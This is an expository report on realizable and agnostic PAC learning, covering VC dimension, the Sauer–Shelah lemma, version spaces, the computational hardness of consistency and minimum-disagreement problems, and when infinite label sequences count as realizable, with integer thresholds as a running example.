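# Realizable and agnostic learning: what realizability means for samples, sequences and distributions, and how many examples each setting needs

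## What are the two settings, and what terms does one need to compare them?

Realizable and agnostic learning are the two standard settings for studying how to learn a classification rule from examples. Both belong to the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, and both start with a fixed collection of candidate rules. In the realizable setting, some rule in the collection classifies the data without error, or at least the collection contains rules with error as close to zero as one likes. The agnostic setting assumes nothing about how the data relate to the collection. Errors may then be unavoidable, so the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule in the collection.

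### Examples, rules and errors

An *instance* x is the thing to classify, such as an email, a list of medical measurements or a whole number. Its *label* y is 0 or 1, and the pair (x, y) is an *example*. A *hypothesis* h is a rule that gives every instance a label. The *hypothesis class* H is the fixed set of hypotheses one judges the data against. Many papers call it a "concept class".

The examples come from a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), which the learner does not know. The usual assumption is that the sample is *i.i.d.*, short for independent and identically distributed: every example comes from the same P, and no example affects another. The *risk* of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example, and its *empirical risk* is the fraction of the sample S = (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) that it mislabels:

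er(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]

êr(h) = (number of i with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

The learner can compute the empirical risk, but the goal is a small risk. The *best-in-class risk*, L*, is the infimum of er(h) over the class, which is the largest number that is at most the risk of every hypothesis in the class. The class may contain hypotheses with risks arbitrarily close to L* but none with risk equal to it. A learner's *excess risk* is its own risk minus L*.

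The running example is the class of *integer thresholds*. Its instances are the integers 1, 2, 3, …, and for each z = 0, 1, 2, … it contains one threshold h_z, which outputs 1 on an instance x when x is at most z and 0 otherwise. For example, h₃ outputs 1 on 1, 2 and 3 and outputs 0 from 4 onwards, and h₀ outputs 0 everywhere. The rule that outputs 1 on every instance is not in the class, because each h_z outputs 0 on z + 1.

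The most obvious way to learn is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM): choose a hypothesis in the class with the fewest errors on the sample. Given the examples (2, 1), (5, 1) and (9, 0), ERM can return h₅, h₆, h₇ or h₈, none of which makes a mistake. Given (2, 1), (5, 0), (7, 1) and (9, 0), every threshold makes at least one mistake, because a threshold that outputs 1 on 7 also outputs 1 on 5. ERM then returns a hypothesis with one error in four, which either misclassifies 7 (h₂, h₃ or h₄) or misclassifies 5 (h₇ or h₈).

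ERM is a *proper* learner, one whose output always belongs to the class. An *improper* learner may output any rule, such as "1 on even numbers", which no threshold matches. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (2026) draws the same distinction in both settings. In the agnostic setting, an improper learner can have lower risk than the best hypothesis in the class, so its excess risk can be negative.

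### The two goals

No learner can promise a good rule with certainty, because a random sample can always turn out to be misleading. All n examples might happen to show the same instance. The guarantee therefore has two tolerances. The accuracy ε says how much error is acceptable (the "approximately correct" part), and the confidence parameter δ says how often the learner may fail to achieve it (the "probably" part). Write ĥ for the rule that the learner outputs after seeing n examples, and let m(ε, δ) be a number of examples that depends on the class and the tolerances but not on P. The realizable goal is that, whenever n is at least m(ε, δ),

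Pr[er(ĥ) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ for every distribution P with L* = 0.

The agnostic goal is that, whenever n is at least m(ε, δ),

Pr[er(ĥ) ≤ L* + ε] ≥ 1 − δ for every distribution P.

The probability Pr is over the draw of the sample and any randomness in the learner. The smallest m(ε, δ) that works is the *sample complexity*. It is a worst-case measure because it has to cover every allowed distribution, and a particular P may well need far fewer examples.

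*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) covers both settings with a single definition, in which a learner must succeed on every distribution in a fixed set. For an agnostic learner the set contains all distributions, and for a realizable learner it contains those with L* = 0. An agnostic learner is therefore also a realizable learner, since L* + ε equals ε when L* = 0. It is harder to determine whether a realizable learner can be converted into an agnostic one, and how many examples that would take.

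Krishnamurthy's *Lecture 3* (2017) gives two reasons why L* might not be zero. One is noise in the labels. Suppose x is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to 10, and its label follows h₄ except that it is flipped at random with probability 0.1. Then h₄ has risk 0.1 and no threshold does better. The other reason is that the class may not contain the right rule. Suppose instead that x has the same distribution but there is no noise, and the label is 1 exactly when x is even. The labels now follow a simple rule, but every threshold gets at least five of the ten integers wrong, so L* = 1/2.

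In that last case, a learner with excess risk at most ε may still be wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing. The agnostic goal compares the learner with the class, so meeting it ensures little accuracy when the class is a bad fit. The realizable goal requires a small error outright, but it does not cover distributions like this one.

"Agnostic" does not mean free of assumptions, either. The examples still have to be i.i.d. in the goal above.

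### VC dimension and uniform convergence

The class of integer thresholds is infinite but seems very limited. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this limitation using the labellings a class can produce on finite sets of instances. A class *shatters* a set of k instances if its hypotheses produce all 2ᵏ possible labellings of that set. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large finite sets.

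The integer thresholds have VC dimension 1. Any single integer x is shattered, because h₀ labels it 0 and hₓ labels it 1. No pair of integers a < b is shattered, because no threshold labels a with 0 and b with 1. If h_z outputs 1 on b, then z ≥ b > a, so it also outputs 1 on a. Hence no larger set is shattered either.

Thresholds can label r distinct integers in only r + 1 ways, one for each place where the 1s can stop. For ten integers, that is 11 labellings out of a possible 1,024. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, gave the same count for their first example, the rays x ≤ a on the real line. They also proved that, for any class of rules, the maximum number of labellings of r points is either 2ʳ for every r or at most rⁿ + 1 for some fixed n.

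The law of large numbers makes the empirical risk a good estimate of the risk for a single hypothesis chosen in advance. But ERM uses the sample to choose a hypothesis that does well on it, so that hypothesis's empirical risk can be far below its risk. Suppose the class contains every possible rule, the instances are drawn uniformly from a million integers, and every label is 1. After a thousand examples, ERM could return the rule that outputs 1 on the integers in the sample and 0 on all the others. That rule has empirical risk zero and risk at least 0.999.

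*Uniform convergence* rules this out. It says that a large enough sample makes the empirical risk and the risk close for all hypotheses in the class at once:

Pr[ |êr(h) − er(h)| ≤ ε for all h in H ] ≥ 1 − δ

with a sample size that again does not depend on P. Vapnik and Chervonenkis bounded the probability that this fails by a product. One factor is the maximum number of labellings of 2n points, and the other shrinks exponentially in n. For thresholds the first factor is only 2n + 1, so the exponential soon wins, and the same is true of any class with finite VC dimension.

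Once uniform convergence holds, it takes one line to show that ERM meets the agnostic goal. Suppose every empirical risk is within ε/2 of the corresponding risk, and let ĥ be the output of ERM. Then for any h in the class,

er(ĥ) ≤ êr(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ êr(h) + ε/2 ≤ er(h) + ε.

The middle step holds because ĥ makes the fewest errors on the sample, and the outer steps use uniform convergence. Since h was arbitrary, er(ĥ) is at most L* + ε. The argument works even if the class contains no best hypothesis.

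For binary classification, a concept class is learnable in either setting exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. Ignoring the term for δ, the best possible sample complexity grows like d/ε in the realizable setting and d/ε² in the agnostic one, as Zou (2026) sets out in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*.

### Where the two settings came from

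The mathematics of agnostic learning is older than the PAC model it is said to generalize. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of their results in July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. The paper is about probability, specifically when the observed frequencies of a whole class of events converge uniformly to their probabilities. To apply it to learning, one takes the events to be "h mislabels the example", one for each hypothesis h. In 1974 they proved general bounds for what people now call the agnostic setting, according to the short history in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026).

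That model goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Its setting was realizable, since the target was a Boolean program from a known class. The learner could request random positive examples, drawn from an arbitrary distribution, and could also ask an oracle whether a given instance was positive. It then had to output a program from the same class that never accepted a negative instance and rarely rejected a positive one. A single parameter served as both ε and δ, though Valiant remarked that two would be more precise.

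Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time. Sample complexity doesn't measure running time, so a class can require few examples and still take a great deal of computation to learn. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected Valiant's model to the VC dimension in 1989.

David Haussler's decision-theoretic framework of 1992 removed the assumption that the labels come from a rule in a known class. It allowed the label to be random given the instance and measured the learner against the best rule in its class. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie named this setting "agnostic" learning in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994), which built on Haussler's work but focused mainly on computing time. They chose "agnostic" for its root, "not known", because the designer of the algorithm may know nothing about the target function. As far as they could recall, the term first came up in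 a conversation that Kearns and Schapire had with Sally Goldman and Ron Rivest. It was in print by 1992, when the conference version of the paper appeared (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1992).

Their "agnostic PAC model" was slightly narrower than the modern one. It allowed any Boolean function as the target, but a function gives each instance only one label, so the same instance could not appear with both labels. The definition now in general use allows any distribution over pairs of instances and labels, including noisy ones. Even in their narrower model, they found strong evidence that learning simple conjunctions ("this feature and that one") is computationally intractable.

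### Three things that can be realizable

So far "realizable" has described a distribution, but the word applies to data as well. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, give three definitions side by side:

- A finite sample is realizable if some hypothesis in the class has zero empirical risk on it.
- An infinite sequence of examples is realizable if every finite prefix of it is a realizable sample.
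- A distribution is realizable if its best-in-class risk L* is zero.

Some sources define the word differently for distributions. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, requires a hypothesis in the class with risk exactly zero, a condition called *strictly realizable* in this report. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, requires every rule that could be the true one to belong to the hypothesis class, and this definition does not mention the distribution.

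## When is a finite sample realizable, and what does that show?

A finite sample of n examples is realizable when

min êr(h) over all h in H = 0,

that is, when at least one hypothesis in the class agrees with every label in the sample. Hanneke and Moran write this definition with a minimum and the one for distributions with an infimum. A minimum is enough here because the number of errors on n examples is a whole number. The empirical risk can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and any non-empty collection of these n + 1 values has a smallest member. Some hypothesis therefore attains the minimum even if the class is infinite. The risk under a distribution can take infinitely many values, so it may have no minimum.

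This argument works only when the labels are 0 or 1. Daskalakis and Golowich (2024) note in *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* that if the labels are real numbers and the error is the distance between prediction and label, an infinite class may have no best hypothesis even on a finite sample.

A sample is realizable by an integer threshold exactly when every instance with label 1 is smaller than every instance with label 0. In the sample (4, 1), (11, 0), (1, 1), (7, 0), the largest instance with label 1 is 4 and the smallest with label 0 is 7, so h₄, h₅ and h₆ all fit. If we add (9, 1), no threshold fits all five examples, because 9 has label 1 but is larger than 7, which has label 0. The minimum empirical risk is then 1/5, since h₄ misclassifies only the instance 9 and h₉ misclassifies only the instance 7.

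A richer class might contain a rule that fits those five examples, but no class can fit both (5, 1) and (5, 0), because a hypothesis gives each instance one label. UBC's lecture slides *PAC learning + uniform convergence* (2022) use such a pair to introduce the agnostic setting. In general, if an instance appears p times with label 1 and q times with label 0, every hypothesis makes at least min(p, q) errors on it.

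### How many labellings are realizable

If the class shatters the instances in a sample, every labelling of them is realizable, so the sample's realizability reveals nothing about the labels. This happens easily with *halfspaces*. A halfspace outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the coordinates of x reaches some threshold. In the plane, the 1s lie on one side of a straight line. Halfspaces shatter any three points in the plane that do not lie on a line, and their VC dimension in k dimensions is k + 1. With 99 measurements per patient, a halfspace can therefore fit any yes-or-no diagnoses for 100 patients, provided the 100 points do not all lie on one hyperplane.

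Thresholds are at the other extreme, since they can produce only n + 1 labellings of n distinct integers. For n = 20, only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings are realizable. If fair coin tosses determined the 20 labels, the sample would be realizable about once in 50,000 attempts. A realizable sample of this size is therefore strong evidence that the labels are not coin tosses. It doesn't prove that the distribution is realizable, because errors may be too rare to have appeared in the sample.

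The *Sauer–Shelah lemma* gives a bound for every class with finite VC dimension d. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published it independently in 1972, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a version slightly earlier. On any n distinct points, the number of realizable labellings is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. When n ≥ d ≥ 1, this sum is at most (en/d)ᵈ, with e ≈ 2.718. For fixed d it grows like a power of n.

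To prove the bound, let F be the set of labellings that the class produces on the n points, and let |F| be its size. It is enough to show that F shatters at least |F| subsets of the points, counting the empty set, because every shattered subset has at most d points and the sum above counts all subsets with at most d points.

If F contains a single labelling, it shatters the empty set and the claim holds. Otherwise, two labellings in F differ on some point x. Let F₀ be the labellings with 0 on x, and F₁ those with 1 on x. Both are smaller than F, so by induction they shatter at least |F₀| and |F₁| subsets, none of which contains x. If only one of them shatters a subset T, then F shatters T too. If both do, F shatters T and also T with x added. So F shatters at least |F₀| + |F₁| = |F| subsets.

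For d = 1 the bound is n + 1, which thresholds attain. For 20 points it allows 1,351 labellings when d = 3, about 0.13% of all possible labellings, but 616,666 when d = 10, about 59%. The bound is exactly half of all labellings at n = 2d + 1, and the proportion falls quickly as n grows further. By this count, realizability is informative only when the sample is a good deal larger than the VC dimension.

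### The version space

The *version space* of a sample is the set of hypotheses that agree with all of its labels. A sample is realizable exactly when its version space is not empty. Each new example (x, y) removes the hypotheses that give x the other label, so the version space can shrink or stay the same but never grow. The five examples above have this effect on the thresholds:

| Example added | Thresholds left | Number left |
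|---|---|---|
| None yet | h₀, h₁, h₂, … | Infinitely many |
| (4, 1) | h₄, h₅, h₆, … | Infinitely many |
| (11, 0) | h₄ to h₁₀ | 7 |
| (1, 1) | h₄ to h₁₀ | 7 |
| (7, 0) | h₄, h₅, h₆ | 3 |
| (9, 1) | None | 0 |

The example (1, 1) rules out no thresholds, because all seven remaining thresholds output 1 on 1. After four examples, the three remaining thresholds differ only in how they label 5 and 6. A learner that can assume the sample will stay realizable can therefore infer the label of every other integer.

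Without that assurance, one wrong label can remove the right rule from the version space. Suppose h₅ is the right rule and the label of 9 is a recording error. The last example then removes h₅ along with every other remaining hypothesis, and no later example can restore it. In the agnostic setting, a learner has to count each hypothesis's errors instead of discarding it at its first error.

A learner rarely needs to list the version space. The UBC slides show this with *conjunctions*, rules that require some features to be present and others to be absent. Each requirement is a *literal*, so six features a to f give twelve literals: a, not-a, b, not-b and so on. The learner starts with the conjunction of all twelve and crosses out every literal that is false in any example with label 1. In the slides, these examples are 011011, 001001 and 111011, which leave "c and not-d and f".

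The learner then checks this conjunction on the examples with label 0. If the conjunction outputs 0 on all of them, as it does in the slides, the sample is realizable. If it outputs 1 on any example with label 0, no conjunction fits the sample, because any conjunction that fits the examples with label 1 can use only the surviving literals and so would also output 1 on that example.

### Finding a perfect fit and finding the fewest errors

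The *consistency problem* is to decide whether some hypothesis fits the whole sample and, if so, to find one. The *minimum-disagreement problem* is to find a hypothesis with the fewest errors, as ERM must when the sample may not be realizable. This is the same as finding the largest realizable part of the sample, since the hypothesis with the fewest errors fits the most examples. Solving the minimum-disagreement problem also solves the consistency problem.

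Both are easy for thresholds, because a learner can sort the instances and try every place where the 1s could stop. For halfspaces, they differ greatly in difficulty. A halfspace with weights w and threshold θ fits the sample if w·x ≥ θ for every x with label 1 and w·x < θ for every x with label 0. Rescaling w and θ turns the second condition into w·x ≤ θ − 1. These are linear inequalities in the unknowns w and θ, and linear programming solves them in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

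The minimum-disagreement problem for halfspaces is *NP-hard*, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers believe the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that no such algorithm exists. *Computational Hardness of Learning* (Blum, 2018) gives a short proof of NP-hardness that starts from the NP-hard problem of finding a graph's largest *independent set* (a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them).

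A graph with n vertices can be turned into a sample in n dimensions. The origin gets label 0. For each vertex i, the point with a 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere gets label 1. For each edge between i and j, the point with a 1 in coordinates i and j and 0 elsewhere gets label 0. Each example labeled 0 appears n + 1 times in the sample. Misclassifying one of these points therefore adds more errors than misclassifying all n vertex points, so a halfspace with the fewest errors classifies every point labeled 0 correctly.

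Let I be the set of vertices that the best halfspace labels correctly. The origin has label 0, so θ > 0, and each vertex i in I has weight wᵢ ≥ θ. If vertices i and j in I shared an edge, the halfspace would mislabel that edge, because wᵢ + wⱼ ≥ 2θ > θ. So I is an independent set. Conversely, for any independent set, the halfspace with weight 1 on its vertices, weight −1 on the rest, and θ = 1/2 mislabels only the vertices outside the set. The fewest possible errors is therefore n minus the size of the largest independent set.

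Even finding a nearly best halfspace is hard. In an early result, Amaldi and Kann showed that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 261/262 of the best possible number of correct labels. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) describes later improvements and proves a much stronger result. Even if some conjunction fits 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that fits 51%, although always giving the more common label fits at least half. The result still holds if 99% is replaced by any figure below 100% and 51% by any figure above 50%. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a number of errors within a constant factor of the minimum. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) also uses this consequence.

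These results have two limits. They need the dimension to grow, because in a fixed dimension the Sauer–Shelah bound leaves only polynomially many labellings, and an algorithm can go through them all. They also apply only to algorithms that must output a halfspace. For improper learners, Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, found no NP-hardness results in the literature. However, Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami had shown that agnostic learning of halfspaces is hard for improper learners too if the Ajtai–Dwork cryptosystem is secure.

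NP-hardness also leaves open how much more than polynomial time a problem needs. Sharper estimates used to rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem in logic, takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, but the NP-hardness results here never depended on it.

### When even a perfect fit is hard to find

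For some classes, the consistency problem is NP-hard. Blum proves this for rules that output 1 exactly when two halfspaces both output 1, although a single halfspace is easy to fit. According to Shalev-Shwartz (2015), Blum and Rivest showed in 1992 that deciding whether a sample is realizable is NP-hard even for a two-layer neural network with three hidden neurons.

The standard example is *3-term DNF* (disjunctive normal form), the class of rules that output 1 when at least one of three conjunctions holds. Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, showed that its consistency problem is NP-hard by reducing graph 3-colouring to it. Graph 3-colouring is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a graph's vertices so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The reduction turns a graph into a sample with one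 feature per vertex. Vertex i becomes an example with label 1 in which feature i is 0 and every other feature is 1. An edge between i and j becomes an example with label 0 in which features i and j are 0 and the rest are 1.

A valid colouring gives a rule that fits the sample, with one conjunction for each colour. The conjunction for a colour requires feature j for every vertex j *not* of that colour. Each vertex's example satisfies the conjunction for its own colour. An edge's example could satisfy a conjunction only if both ends of the edge had that conjunction's colour, which cannot happen in a valid colouring.

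Conversely, a rule that fits gives a valid colouring if each vertex is coloured by the first of the three conjunctions that its example satisfies. If neighbours i and j had the same colour, both their examples would satisfy the same conjunction, so it could not require feature i or j to be present, or any feature to be absent. The edge's example would then also satisfy it, despite having label 0.

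A fast proper learner could solve the same problem. If it draws examples uniformly from this sample, and ε is set below one over the number of examples, then any rule with risk at most ε makes no errors on the sample. The learner would therefore find a colouring with high probability whenever one exists. Pitt and Valiant conclude that no proper learner for 3-term DNF runs in polynomial time unless RP = NP, where RP is a class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

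An improper learner can avoid this problem by looking for a *3-CNF* (conjunctive normal form) instead, which is a conjunction of clauses that each require at least one of up to three literals to be true. Any 3-term DNF can be multiplied out into a 3-CNF. With n features there are at most about 8n³ such clauses, so the learner can treat each clause as a literal and use the crossing-out method. It finds a 3-CNF that fits the sample whenever some 3-term DNF does. Finding one does not show that a 3-term DNF fits, because 3-CNFs also fit some samples that no 3-term DNF can. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, calls results like Pitt and Valiant's "representation-dependent" because they restrict the form of the learner's output.

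Deciding whether a sample is realizable can also be much easier than finding a hypothesis that fits it. Daskalakis and Golowich show this with a class on the positive integers. For each pair of primes p and q, the class contains a hypothesis that outputs 1 only on p, q and pq. For each n that is not a product of two primes, it contains a hypothesis that outputs 1 only on n. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a sample is realizable, and the single example (n, 1) always is. But if n = pq, the only hypothesis that fits is the one for p and q, so finding it means factoring n. Much of cryptography relies on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor such numbers.

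Daskalakis and Golowich showed that a learner can meet the realizable goal by asking only whether various samples are realizable. It needs polynomially many queries and a number of examples that grows roughly like d³ instead of d. For the agnostic goal, their learner has to ask for the minimum empirical risk of a sample, but not for the hypothesis that attains it. With these minimum values, the learner can find a largest realizable subsample by going through the examples once and deleting each one whose removal lowers the minimum number of errors.

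## Why is an infinite sequence judged by its finite prefixes?

In some learning problems the examples never stop arriving, and the learner has to predict each label before seeing it. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, judge such data by the same prefix definition as Hanneke and Moran. In symbols, an infinite sequence (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … is realizable if

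for every T there is an h in H with h(xₜ) = yₜ for all t ≤ T.

The hypothesis may change with T. A stronger definition would require a single hypothesis to fit the whole sequence:

there is an h in H with h(xₜ) = yₜ for all t.

Some authors use "realizable" for the stronger condition. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023), for example, calls an infinite path of questions and answers realizable only if one hypothesis agrees with all of it.

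The prefix definition requires the version space to be non-empty after every prefix, while the stronger definition requires some single hypothesis to stay in it forever. For a finite class the two are equivalent, because every hypothesis that fails does so at some finite time, and any hypothesis left after the last failure fits the whole sequence. They are also equivalent when the sequence contains only finitely many different instances, since some prefix contains them all.

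Integer thresholds show that every finite prefix of a sequence can be realizable even when the whole sequence is not. In the sequence (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1), …, every integer has label 1. The threshold h_T fits the first T examples, so every prefix is realizable. But only the rule that outputs 1 on every integer fits the whole sequence, and that rule is not in the class. Infinitely many thresholds fit any given prefix, but each of them eventually mislabels a later example.

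For thresholds, this happens only when every label is 1 and the instances are unbounded. If some instance a has label 0, every instance with label 1 is smaller than a, so the threshold at the largest of them fits the whole sequence. If no instance has label 1, h₀ fits. If every label is 1 and the instances are bounded, the threshold at the largest instance fits.

### Adding the missing rules

On any finite set of integers, some threshold h_z agrees with the rule that outputs 1 on every integer, because h_z outputs 1 on every x up to z.

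A rule g is a *pointwise limit* of H if, for every finite set of instances, some hypothesis in H agrees with g on the whole set. The *closure* of H, written cl(H), is the set of all such rules, including every hypothesis in H. When the instances are the positive integers, g belongs to the closure exactly when there are hypotheses f₁, f₂, … in H such that fₙ agrees with g on 1, …, n. For each x, fₙ(x) then equals g(x) whenever n ≥ x.

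The closure of the integer thresholds adds just one rule, the constant 1. Any other rule outside the class outputs 0 on some a and 1 on some larger b, and no threshold agrees with it on both. Closure can add many more rules to other classes. *Computable universal online learning* (Kalociński and Steifer, 2025) discusses the class of rules that output 1 on only finitely many integers. The closure of this class contains every rule on the integers, because any finite pattern of labels occurs in the class.

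With labels 0 and 1, a sequence is realizable exactly when some rule in cl(H) fits all of it. Kalociński and Steifer prove this for instances that are whole numbers. One direction is immediate. If g in cl(H) fits the sequence, then for each T some hypothesis in H agrees with g on x₁, …, x_T and therefore fits the first T examples.

The other direction uses a diagonal argument. Suppose every prefix is realizable, and for each T, let f_T be a hypothesis in H that fits the first T examples. The integers are countable, so we can list all the instances as a₁, a₂, ….

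1. Each f_T labels a₁ with 0 or 1, so at least one of these labels occurs for infinitely many T. Let g(a₁) be such a label, and keep only the T for which f_T(a₁) = g(a₁).
2. Among the T that remain, at least one label of a₂ occurs infinitely often. Let g(a₂) be such a label, discard the other T, and continue in the same way through the list.

After k steps, infinitely many T remain, and their hypotheses all agree with g on a₁, …, aₖ, so g belongs to cl(H). It also fits every example (xₜ, yₜ). The point xₜ appears in the list as some aₖ, and since infinitely many T remain after step k, at least one of them satisfies T ≥ t. The hypothesis for that T fits (xₜ, yₜ) and agrees with g on aₖ = xₜ, so g(xₜ) = yₜ.

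The real numbers cannot be listed in this way, but a sequence contains only countably many instances, so the argument still works for those. Extending g to all the other instances takes Tychonoff's theorem, which implies that the set of all 0/1 rules is *compact* for any set of instances. In a compact set, if each of a series of non-empty closed subsets contains the next, some point belongs to them all. For T = 1, 2, 3, …, the sets of rules in cl(H) that fit the first T examples form such a series, and any rule in all of them fits the whole sequence.

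On any finite set of instances, each rule in cl(H), which is H with its limits added, agrees with some hypothesis in H. The two classes therefore produce the same labellings of every finite set, so they shatter the same sets and have the same VC dimension. For example, the class of thresholds has VC dimension 1, and still does after adding the rule that always outputs 1.

The closure is also the largest class containing H that produces no new labelling of any finite set. On every finite set, each rule in such a class agrees with some hypothesis in H, which is the definition of a pointwise limit. Under the prefix definition, H and cl(H) have the same realizable sequences. Under the stronger definition, a sequence can be realizable for cl(H) but not for H, although the two classes have the same realizable finite samples.

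The added rules can still matter to a learner that has to run on a computer. Kalociński and Steifer construct a class of computable rules that a program can list, but whose closure contains an uncomputable rule. They start with a set of finite binary strings that contains every prefix of its members, and a program can decide which strings are in the set. Only countably many infinite strings have all their prefixes in the set, but at least one is uncomputable. Each hypothesis in the class follows one of the finite strings and then outputs 0 forever.

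The closure of this class is countable, so a learner can go through its rules one by one and make only finitely many wrong predictions on any realizable sequence. But no computer program can do this. Kalociński and Steifer show that a program can succeed on every realizable sequence only if every rule in the closure is computable. They also loosen the definition of a proper learner to let it output any rule in the closure. Under the usual definition, a class could have a proper learner only if it contained all its limits.

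### When there are infinitely many labels

The diagonal argument works only if there are finitely many labels, since otherwise no label of a₁ has to occur infinitely often. With infinitely many labels, even the closure may contain no rule that fits the sequence. Suppose the instances are 0, 1, 2, …, and for each n the class contains a hypothesis that outputs n on the instance 0, outputs 1 on 1, …, n, and outputs 0 on everything larger. Every prefix of (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1), … is realizable. Any pointwise limit of these hypotheses outputs some whole number m on the instance 0, so the hypotheses converging to it must eventually output m there too. Only the hypothesis with n = m does so, and it outputs 0 on m + 1, where the sequence has label 1.

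*Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses* (Tsir Cohen, Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026) gives a condition under which the prefix definition and the stronger one agree, even with infinitely many labels. The condition is that each hypothesis has a parameter θ from a compact set Θ, such as a closed and bounded set of real numbers, and that its prediction h(θ, x) varies continuously with θ for each fixed x. Then, if every prefix of a sequence is realizable, one hypothesis in H fits the whole sequence. The paper states this lemma for paths through an infinite tree, but the proof works for any sequence.

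Let Θ_T be the set of parameters whose hypotheses fit the first T examples. It is non-empty because the prefix is realizable. It is closed because h(θ, x) is continuous in θ, so a limit of parameters that give the label yₜ on xₜ also gives that label. Θ_{T+1} is contained in Θ_T because a hypothesis that fits the first T+1 examples also fits the first T. Because the parameter space is compact, some θ lies in every Θ_T, and its hypothesis fits every example.

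To apply this to the integer thresholds, we give h_z the parameter θ = 1/(z + 1). The parameters 1, 1/2, 1/3, … do not form a compact set, because they approach 0 without including it. On the all-1 sequence, Θ_T is the set {1/(T + 1), 1/(T + 2), …}, so no parameter belongs to every Θ_T. Adding the parameter 0 for the constant rule 1 makes the parameter set compact. The predictions remain continuous, so the lemma now applies.

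Compactness alone is not enough. Let c range over the compact interval [0, 1], and let the hypothesis for c output 1 on real numbers x ≤ c and 0 on larger ones. Every prefix of (1, 0), (1/2, 1), (2/3, 1), (3/4, 1), … is realizable. But no single c fits them all, because it would have to be less than 1 and also at least 1 − 1/n for every n. The lemma does not apply because the prediction on x jumps from 0 to 1 when c reaches x.

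Tsir Cohen and colleagues consider the assumption mild and mention neural networks with bounded weights as one case it covers. That is reasonable for networks with real-valued outputs, but the assumption is much more restrictive for classifiers that output 0 or 1. If the parameter ranges over an interval, a prediction that varies continuously with the parameter can never switch between 0 and 1, so all the hypotheses must be the same.

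Their example of a class where the two definitions differ uses binary digits. The instances are 1, 2, 3, …, the labels are real numbers, and there is one hypothesis for each n = 0, 1, 2, …:

hₙ(k) = k × (the k-th binary digit of n, counting from the right).

For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so h₁₃ outputs 1, 0, 3 and 4 on the first four instances and 0 from then on. A hypothesis fits the first K examples of the sequence (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), … if the last K binary digits of n are all 1, which is true of n = 2ᴷ − 1. No hypothesis fits the whole sequence, because n would need infinitely many 1s in binary, and no whole number has that. The parameters 0, 1, 2, …, treated as separate points, do not form a compact set. Without the factor k, the class would consist of the rules that output 1 on only finitely many integers.

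The factor is there because their main theorem concerns trees in which the two possible labels at each step get further apart. They remark that their two kinds of tree coincide when the set of labels is compact, as it is for 0 and 1. This is true because labels in a compact set cannot keep getting further apart, so no such tree exists. The remark does not carry over to sequences with labels 0 and 1, as the integer thresholds show. For sequences, the class itself also has to contain its pointwise limits.

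### Violations, order and changing targets

Under the prefix definition, a sequence that is not realizable has a finite prefix that no hypothesis fits, so checking longer and longer prefixes eventually reveals the violation. Under the stronger definition, the all-1 sequence would not be realizable by thresholds, even though some threshold fits each of its finite prefixes. Bousquet and colleagues need violations to appear at a finite time because they analyse learning as an infinite game. A theorem of Gale and Stewart guarantees that one of the two players has a winning strategy if one player's wins are always settled after finitely many rounds.

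No finite prefix can confirm that an infinite sequence is realizable. After any realizable prefix, the next example could repeat x₁ with the opposite label, and no hypothesis in any class can fit both labels. Even if contradictory labels never occur, a later example can still rule out every hypothesis in the class. For example, after a threshold learner sees (5, 1) and (6, 0), only one threshold can be right if the sequence is realizable, but the next example could be (9, 1), which no threshold fits together with the first two.

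Although the definition refers to prefixes, the order of the examples does not affect whether a sequence is realizable. Any finite selection of examples lies inside some prefix, and any part of a realizable sample is realizable. So a sequence is realizable exactly when every finite selection from it is. Rearranging a realizable sequence, repeating examples or leaving some out cannot make it unrealizable. The order does affect how soon a violation appears. If (9, 1) and (7, 0) come first, no threshold fits after two examples, but if they are a million places apart, some threshold may fit every prefix until the second of them arrives.

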